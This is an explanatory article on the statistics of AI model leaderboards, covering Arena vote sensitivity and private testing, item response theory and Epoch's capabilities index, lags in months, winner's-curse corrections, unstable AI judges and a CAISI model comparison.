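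Huang and colleagues got the 0.003% figure by choosing the two votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The figure is also a share of all votes, most of which involve neither leader, so the same two votes would be an even smaller share if the leaderboard added thousands of votes about other models.

The current list is larger, but removing a small number of votes could still change its leader. On 18 November the leader was four points ahead. It had 4,273 votes, so removing one of its wins over an equally rated model would lower its rating by a little under a tenth of a point. By this rough calculation, it would lose first place after about 50 well-chosen removals, or around 0.0005% of Arena's nine million votes.

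Reversing votes is more effective than removing them. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader in the same older set of Arena votes by reversing three results. In their own search, the same change took five removals or nine added votes. They also tested how many changes it took for the lower model to overtake the higher one by more than the margins of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but was still possible in several of their seven data sets by altering up to 5% of the votes. Random changes barely affected the overall order.

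### Private tests before release

Developers can also gain points by choosing which models to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena votes and found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions under codenames and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena.

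The highest of several noisy ratings is too high on average. To demonstrate this, researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. With noise of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing versions that really differ, but their results are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Part of any such gain is legitimate, because a company that tests several versions can find one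 that users prefer. An operator could remove the part due to luck by discarding the votes from before the release and rating the chosen version only on new ones.

Arena defends the practice by arguing that companies already test many variations internally, and that testing them in public lets users influence which ones move forward. A codenamed model joins the public list only if it meets the company's criteria for release and Arena's own requirements. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the list includes only models available to the general public. These rules don't meet the main demand of Singh and colleagues, which was that Arena publish the score of every version it tests.

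### How opponents and prompts change the ratings

If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes perfectly, an AI model's opponents would affect only the precision of its rating. In practice, AI models have different strengths and weaknesses, so the choice of opponents can also change the rating itself. In the earlier example with nine tasks, models 1 and 2 have equal ratings until the fourth model joins, and then model 2 leads by about 65 points.

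Removing models can have similar effects. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of models with open weights and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on the prompts and opponents it faced while active.

The team simulated four models and two kinds of task, with most of the early matches using one kind and most of the later matches using the other. When one model left halfway through, the final order of the four changed because the remaining models no longer met it on the kind of task that dominated the later matches. In an extreme case, removals could split the models into two groups that never meet, and the results would then contain no information about how the groups compare.

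The mix of prompts can change a model's lead even if the list of models stays the same. Suppose one model wins 80% of comparisons on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. If a tenth of the prompts are hard, it wins 53% overall and leads by 21 points, but if half are hard, it wins 65% and leads by 108 points. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, it noted that their prompts tended to be longer and harder, with more programming, so ratings could shift even for models that hadn't changed.

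Developers can also train for the prompts that Arena's users tend to write. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. An AI judge then compared each version's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points. The score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

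## Ability scales fitted to test results, and gaps stated in months

A Bradley–Terry rating comes from a model's results against other models. Item response theory (IRT) uses nearly the same mathematics, with test items in place of opponents. Solving an item counts as a win, and an item that few models solve gets a high difficulty, just as a strong opponent gets a high rating.

### From right and wrong answers to abilities

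In the one-parameter version, each AI model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance that the model solves the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. One unit therefore equals about 174 points on the chess scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

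Software estimates abilities and difficulties together. It starts with a guess for each and calculates how many items each model should solve. If a model solved more than that, the software raises its ability estimate. If models solved an item less often than expected, the software raises the item's difficulty estimate. Each change affects the other estimates, so the software repeats these steps until expected and actual totals match for every model and every item. When every model attempts every item, the ability estimates rank the models in the same order as their percentage scores but space them differently.

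IRT is more useful when scores are missing. Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, and the items within each are equally hard. Models P and Q score 50% and 76% on the easy test, and models Q and R score 50% and 76% on the hard one. Q is then 200 points above P, and R is 200 points above Q, so R is 400 points above P even though they took no test in common. The fit also predicts that R would score 91% on the easy test and P would score 24% on the hard one.

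The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. If Q had seen the hard test's items during training, its inflated score would make that test look easier and R look weaker.

### One lead, many score gaps

A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving an item by about 3.2. The effect on a test score depends on how hard the test is for the two models.

| Weaker model's score | Score of a model 200 points ahead | Gap in test points |
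|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 5% | 14% | 9 |
| 50% | 76% | 26 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

Two laboratories could test the same pair of models and report gaps of 26 points and 7 points without disagreeing about ability.

### Models that solve every item

A model that solves every item has no finite ability estimate, just as an unbeaten model has no finite Bradley–Terry rating. To get one, the operator has to add harder items, penalize extreme abilities or treat a perfect score as slightly less than perfect.

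Before models reach a perfect score, a few hard items can determine the distance between them. Suppose a test has 990 items that two strong models always solve and ten hard ones. The models solve three and seven of the hard items, so they score 99.3% and 99.7%. If the ten items are equally hard, the ability gap is 294 points. If the weaker model solves one more, its test score rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the ability gap falls to 218.

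The easy items add little information about either model's ability. In the one-parameter version, the information an item provides is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. An item with a 50% chance provides about 25 times as much information as one with a 99% chance. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off this creates for test designers. A test whose items have similar difficulty is precise, but only over a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few items at each level, which makes the results noisy.

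Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at high scores. If 1% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 99%, and only a model that reproduces the mistakes can score higher. One remedy is to rescale scores before fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does this for WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems, by counting the score expected from guessing as 0% and the highest achievable score as 100%.

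### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a version of IRT to whole benchmarks, treating each as one large item. The fit uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of the model's answers to individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

The index also gives each benchmark a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

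expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
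|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point ECI lead, from 140 to 150, corresponds to a lead of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Unlike an Elo point, an ECI point does not multiply the odds by a fixed amount. An eight-point ECI lead multiplies the odds by 1.9 on WeirdML and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

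Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

That equal spacing comes from the assumed S-curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, also tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. On the straight line, going from 90% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 59%, but on the S-curve it takes the same gain as going from 50% to 92%. The data are therefore little help in judging how far apart two models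 near the top of a benchmark are.

The researchers' other checks were more reassuring. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchored the scale made little difference. Including models with fewer scores produced more outliers but similar overall results.

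They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with benchmarks those developers ignore. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first set, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model. In the same data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Stata, a statistics software company, notes that IRT abilities are independent of the choice of items only if the IRT model fits the data exactly. Adding more programming benchmarks would probably raise the ability estimates for Claude models.

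Epoch AI gives each capability score a 90% interval. In its September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval for OpenAI's older o1 was less than half as wide. Part of the reason is that the intervals are relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition. Another reason is probably that few hard benchmarks have a good spread of scores. The Rosetta Stone paper suggests that its fit may have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models scored near zero on them. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may get too large a lead until other models' results lower the estimated difficulty.

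Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%, so a perfect score doesn't produce an infinite capability estimate. It also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

New results can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was four points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark in May and nine points ahead by September.

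### Turning a gap into months

The simplest way to turn a gap in ability into a lag is to fit a straight line to the best scores over time:

lag in months = 12 × gap / points gained per year.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An eight-point gap is therefore a lag of seven months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one. If the leaders speed up, the lag in months shrinks even if the gap in points stays the same.

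Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that models with open weights, which anyone can download, were on average eight points behind the best closed models. It used a different method to estimate the lag at four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To compare the two models, it refitted the index many times on randomly resampled scores. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.

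The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate. The 5% rule favors open-weight models with uncertain scores, because they beat stronger rivals more often in the resampled data. A model with few test results can therefore appear to have a shorter lag.

The choice of reference matters just as much for a single model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the model scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's September data. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to American models on the agency's own tests, once for overall capability and once for cybersecurity.

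| Reference | Date of the reference | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI trend line | September 2025 | 9 months |
| Last record-setting model that GLM-5.2 outscored on ECI (GPT-5 Pro) | October 2025 | 8 months |
| First model to outscore GLM-5.2 on ECI (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI's match for overall capability (GPT-5.2) | December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI's match for cybersecurity (Claude Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | 4 months |

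GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro came out six weeks apart, and GLM-5.2 scored between them. Between releases like these, a trend line shows progress that no actual model had yet made, but it is less affected by the timing or score of any single release.

Matching one model to another uses only the order of the scores, which is an advantage over score gaps and rating gaps. If Epoch AI stretched the top of its scale, GLM-5.2 would still fall between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and the lags of eight and seven months would not change. Any lag calculated from the trend line would change, because the line would move.

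A lag can also depend on the subject of the tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American models in cybersecurity than overall. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the index, compared with May's general lag of four months. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, but that the lag has varied between four and 14 months.

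Gaps in months are safer to compare across years than gaps in points, because the point scale can change. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the open-weight gap at three months, or about seven points, which it described as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 data, those two models are only three points apart. October's seven points and May's eight are therefore on different scales and can't be compared directly.

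Stating a lead over the trend in months requires assuming that the trend will continue, whereas a lag can be measured against models that already exist. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, a figure that depends on extending the trend line seven months into the future.

### When the trailing side catches up

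The choice of scale can also determine whether a gap ever closes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, which by the paper's estimates multiply the effective computing power a fixed budget buys by about 3.8 a year. The leading developer also triples its spending every year, so its effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year.

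Their first theorem covers measures that never fall as compute increases and have an upper limit, such as a score out of 100. On these measures, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, however much faster the leader's compute grows, because both scores rise toward the same limit and the fixed-budget developer takes longer to get there.

If a measure has no upper limit, the trailing developer catches up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. (The theorem assumes that growth eventually follows a regular pattern.) The logarithm of compute roughly counts its digits, and the double logarithm rises by one step each time the number of digits doubles. If going from 10^10 to 10^20 operations gained one step, the next step would take 10^40 operations. If a measure grows exactly as fast as the double logarithm,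 the gap settles at a constant size. If it grows with the logarithm of compute, the gap widens by the same amount each year, and if it grows as a power of compute, the gap widens exponentially.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this by measuring one trend in two ways. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the leader's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, doubles every seven months. From these assumptions, they calculate each developer's chance of completing tasks of a fixed length, with these results for one-hour tasks.

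| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 83% | 49% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

The gap in time horizons keeps growing, while the gap in success peaks at about 34 points and then falls below three. Fogelson and colleagues call their estimates stylized and do not offer them as forecasts. The actual leaders have already moved faster than the trend, which gives a time horizon of about three hours for February 2026. METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 14.5 hours.

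Many familiar measures come in similar pairs, one with a limit and one without. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but Bradley–Terry strength can grow indefinitely in a game without draws. Chess programs keep getting stronger, even though any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A model's error rate on a test can't fall below zero, but the number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no limit. Under one well-known scaling law, each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

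The ECI contains both bounded and unbounded measures. Each of its 41 benchmarks has a maximum score, so a developer with slower-growing compute should eventually catch up on any one benchmark. The capability scale has no maximum, and the Rosetta Stone paper found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. If that continues, the same developer will fall further behind in ECI points every year.

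In this setup, the fixed-budget developer needs about 1.8 years to make the progress the leader makes in one, so its lag grows by more than five months every year on every measure, including those on which the score gap disappears. The lag of open-weight models hasn't grown nearly that fast, probably because their developers are also spending more.

The theorems describe the long run, and several things could delay or prevent catching up in practice. The gap on a bounded measure can widen for years before it narrows. Leading developers may keep better algorithms secret, which would slow progress for everyone else. When only the best model wins anything, as in a contest for a single contract, even a tiny lead can decide the outcome. Scores can also level off on a scale with no formal limit. In some board games, for example, giving a program more time to think eventually stops raising its Elo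 rating.

The difference affects what governments can achieve by restricting computer chips. If a dangerous ability matters mainly once a model passes a fixed threshold, restricting a rival's compute only delays the rival. The same restriction could keep the rival behind permanently if greater ability always brings a further advantage.

### Fewer failures or more finished work

Log-odds are a better guide than percentage scores when failures matter a lot or work comes in long chains. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.9 percentage points but about 400 rating points, because it fails a tenth as often. At a million requests a day, daily failures would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. On jobs of 100 independent steps, the share finished without a mistake would rise from 37% to 90%.

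Percentages are the better guide for someone with a fixed amount of work. An office that processes 100 invoices a month would have one failure a month at 99% and about one a year at 99.9%, so the better model would save less than one correction a month. Improving from 50% to 59% would save nine a month, yet it adds only 63 rating points. Log-odds also magnify differences at the bottom of the scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds the same 400 points as going from 99% to 99.9%, but the office would still have to redo 99 of its 100 invoices.

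## Near ties, sampling noise and the winner's lead

A leaderboard sorts models by score or rating, which keeps their order but discards the size of the gaps between them. In the example table, C's average is more than eight points above A's, and A's is one point above B's, but each gap counts as one place in the ranking.

A small gain therefore moves a model up many places when its rivals have similar scores. In the middle of Arena's November list, for example, five rating points covered 17 places. Chance can reorder models this close together as easily as real improvement can.

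### The standard error of a score

The leaders on SWE-bench Verified solved 396 of its 500 items, or 79.2%. A different 500 items of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points.

The leaders' 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 75.6% to 82.8%. The entries in fifth to seventh place scored 76.8%, so the interval includes the scores of all the top seven. Halving the standard error would take four times as many test items.

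### Comparing two models item by item

The 1.8-point figure overstates the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Both models attempt the same items, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and that shared bad luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Only items that one model solves and the other fails can separate them. If the first model alone solves b items and the second alone solves c, then

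standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

A model with 396 correct answers leads one with 384 by 2.4 points. The table shows how the uncertainty in that lead depends on the number of items that only one of the two models answered correctly.

| Items only one model solves | First model only | Second model only | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
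| 172 | 92 | 80 | 2.6 points | −2.7 to 7.5 |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 points | −0.6 to 5.4 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | 1.1 points | 0.3 to 4.5 |

The first row shows the expected result if the two models' results were unrelated. In the last row, the models mostly solve the same items, and the 2.4-point lead is unlikely to be luck. Readers cannot tell from the two scores alone which row applies, so they can make this comparison only if the operator publishes results for each item.

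Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor substitute for testing the gap directly. Even for unrelated scores with equal standard errors, 95% error bars stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, while the direct test requires only 2.8. Arena's rank intervals depend on such overlaps.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, build rank intervals from the gaps between models. For each model, they count the rivals that are clearly ahead and the rivals that are clearly behind. Among ten models, one with two rivals clearly ahead and three clearly behind could rank anywhere from third to seventh. Because a rank depends on many comparisons, they also widen the interval for each gap to limit the chance that any of these intervals is wrong.

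They applied this to ten models in a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, and let each model's strength vary with the type of prompt. For prompts tagged only as problem solving, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but its interval ran from first to eighth. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked eighth, and its interval covered all ten places. A few results were clear, such as Grok-4's first place for prompts tagged only as specific, where its interval contained no other place.

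### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high because luck helped it come first, as happens with the best of several private versions on Arena. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Xu and colleagues simulate two models that would solve 50.0% and 50.5% of all possible items. On a test of 500 items, the weaker model wins 43% of the time. The winner scores 51.5% on average, although its true ability averages 50.3%. If the true gap is ten points, the better model nearly always wins and its score is hardly inflated.

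The winner's score tends to be more inflated when there are more close rivals. If ten equally good models each had an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the top scorer would be about 2.8 points too high on average. Real models are tested on the same items, so they share much of their sampling error and the inflation is smaller. Keeping the items private does not remove the inflation, because it comes from the limited number of items and not from leaked answers.

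### Estimating how much of a lead is luck

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by resampling the items a leaderboard already has. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure works as follows.

1. They draw 268 items at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each item drawn.
2. They score and rank all the models on this smaller test.
3. For each position, they take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the smaller one. For first place the difference is usually positive, because a lucky draw helped the model get there.
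4. They repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. They multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test of 500 items has less noise than one of 268.
6. They subtract the result from the published score at that position.

In general, the correction for a position is

√(m/N) × average of (score on the smaller test − score on the full test),

where N is the number of items and m, the size of each draw, is N^0.9 rounded down. Drawing fewer items than the test contains matters when models are nearly tied. Part of the observed gap between such models is itself luck, and a full-sized draw would treat that luck as a real difference. The smaller draw adds enough noise to swamp it.

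Xu and colleagues also use the same 5,000 rankings to compute rank intervals. Each model's interval is a range of places that contains its rank in at least 80% of the rankings. To form tiers, they go down the list and keep adding models to a tier as long as all of its rank intervals share at least one place.

### Thirteen models at the top of SWE-bench Verified

The February 2026 copy of the leaderboard had 173 entries, each a language model combined with the software that runs it. The top two entries both used Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software.

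| Place | Score | Correction | Corrected score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | 79.2% | 0.90 | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 0.60 | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | 77.4% | 0.69 | 76.7% | 2–13 |
| 5–7 (tied) | 76.8% | 0.63 | 76.2% | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The correction shrinks the leaders' advantage over third place from 0.4 points to 0.1. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings and the third-placed entry in 26.4%, so the published order of the three is weak evidence of which is best. The two entries tied for ninth had rank intervals from 5th to 21st. Thirteen entries form the top tier, and all of their intervals include sixth place.

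The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9 points that luck is estimated to have added to the current leaders' score, so the headline scores alone could not establish that the new leader was better than the old one. The seven records may still have been real, because the earlier records were inflated too and an item-by-item comparison might have separated the old and new leaders.

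Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The correction for first place exceeded one point on seven of them, and 12 of the 14 had more than one model in the top tier.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
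| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged answers to instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench, judged answers to user requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two tests with 50 items needed the largest corrections. But the corrections for the retail and telecom tests differ by a factor of 12, even though both tests have the same number of items and models. The telecom leader was far enough ahead to come first in 94% of the resampled rankings, so little of its score was luck.

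### Checking the correction

To test the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's items into halves, and repeated this 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the same models on the other half, which they had not used to choose the winner. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. These errors are larger than those on the full tests because each half has fewer items.

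On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average error in the first-placed model's score from 1.96 points to 0.18. It overcorrected the second-placed model's score, which went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low.

They also simulated 100 benchmarks modeled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew each model's true ability. The correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error on a single benchmark fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. A corrected score therefore has little upward bias, but it is still uncertain by a point or two.

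The method assumes that the items are independent random draws from one population and that the list of models is fixed. The proof that it removes most of the inflation also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues call this grouping an idealization and warn that the correction can overshoot when real gaps are about as large as the noise. In their two-model example with a ten-point gap, the correction removed 0.18 points even though there was almost no inflation.

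SWE-bench Verified's items come from only 12 software repositories, so they are not really independent. When Xu and colleagues let all the items from one repository vary together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 points to 1.16. (The 0.90 in the table is an average over the two tied places.) But the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. It grew to 29 when they treated the items as independent again and used 99% rank intervals instead of 80% ones. The estimate of luck in the top score is thus much less sensitive to the choice of method than the number of models in the top tier.

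Their method takes each model's answers as given, although a second run might produce different ones. It also can't detect leaked items. Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Duel* that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions.

### Judges that change their minds

Leaderboards that use an AI model as the judge have another source of noise. Operators usually fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, which should make it choose its most likely output every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether this makes the verdicts repeatable by having each of four judges evaluate the same stored answers from ten models ten times.

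The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not fully consistent. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with fixed reference answers, two runs gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time. Nearly all the changes came from close calls. Among comparisons whose verdict ever changed between runs, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

The ranking was much steadier than the verdicts. The same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, although some neighbors in the middle of the list swapped places. Most of this stability comes from averaging over many prompts. A 4.9% disagreement rate adds a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points to a win rate computed from 500 prompts. The choice of prompts adds about 2.2 points when a model wins half its comparisons.

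Ayyagari also resampled the prompts, drawing the same ones for both models in each comparison. For the main judge, four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models on each list were too close to separate. Ayyagari attributes this to the limited number of prompts, so even a perfectly consistent judge would have left these pairs unresolved.

Other judges behaved differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed about 5%. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 reshuffled their top three or top five in roughly half of all pairs of runs. A stable ranking from one judge therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking from another.

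Disagreement between judges was larger than any one judge's inconsistency. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, though a length limit that cut off some answers may have contributed. Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings expected in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight for every judge that evaluated them.

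Rerunning one judge can't reveal disagreement between judges, and more prompts won't average it away if the judges prefer different things. Prompt format raises a similar problem, because if a format helps one model throughout a test, adding items in that format repeats the advantage. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues on how sensitive leaderboards are to prompt format.

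### A tournament with 50 results

In SWE-Duel, coding agents write tests for each other. One agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the work without being told about the bug, and wins the turn only if its version passes every test, including hidden ones for the bug. Eleven participants, each a model paired with a software harness, played 50 matches of 30 turns.

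Minn and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the match results and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the matches 1,000 times. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software came first, with a 95% rank interval from first to fifth. Claude Opus 4.8 with the mini-swe-agent harness came second, with an interval from first to sixth. The next four participants each had an interval from first to seventh. No participant was clearly different from the next one on the list, but some that were further apart were. Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's own Claude Code software ranked eighth, and its interval, seventh to ninth, did not overlap with the same model's interval with mini-swe-agent.

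Part of the uncertainty comes from the aggregation rule. The tournament had 1,500 turns, but the ratings use only who won each match, so they are based on 50 results. GPT-5.5 with Codex lost one match. A random resample of 50 matches leaves out that loss 36% of the time, and then there is little to limit the model's rating.

Ranking models only by match results can also reverse the order of two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Kimi K2.7 Code in both roles. Opponents failed to fix its bugs in 18.5% of turns, compared with 15.6% for Kimi's, and it fixed 91.9% of its opponents' bugs, compared with 90.4% for Kimi. Kimi still ranked one place higher because it lost two matches and DeepSeek lost three.

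### What a longer test can fix

Adding items reduces sampling noise, but slowly. From their results on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the expected inflation of the top score to half a point would take about 2,500 items, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000. If two models are exactly equal, chance decides which one ranks first, no matter how many items are used.

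A longer test can even strengthen the effect of the aggregation rule. Suppose that any two models in the table of models A, B and C with similar scores on a task get different results on 12% of its items. The next table shows A's lead over B for tests of different lengths.

| Items per task | Lead in average score | Standard error of that lead | Expected lead in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 point | 0.7 points | 30 points |
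| 5,000 | 1 point | 0.2 points | 49 points |
| 50,000 | 1 point | 0.07 points | 50 points |

With 500 items per task, B beats A on about a quarter of the tasks by luck, which limits A's lead in win rate to 30 points. As the number of items increases, these lucky wins disappear and the lead grows to the full 50 points.

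## Recalculating one official comparison under several rules

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the scores with its conclusion on 1 May. Readers can apply other aggregation rules to those scores and see which parts of the conclusion hold.

| Domain | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
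| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The mathematics tasks are based on high-school competitions.

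DeepSeek's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly a prediction. CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used IRT to estimate the score on the full set.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI rated the models with one-parameter IRT, giving equal weight to each of the five domains and to each task within a domain. Among the nine tasks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are the only ones in their domains, so each gets 20% of the weight, while each mathematics contest gets less than 7%. The ratings of these three models have 95% margins of error of just under 30 points. Readers can't reproduce the ratings from the table, because CAISI fitted them to 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

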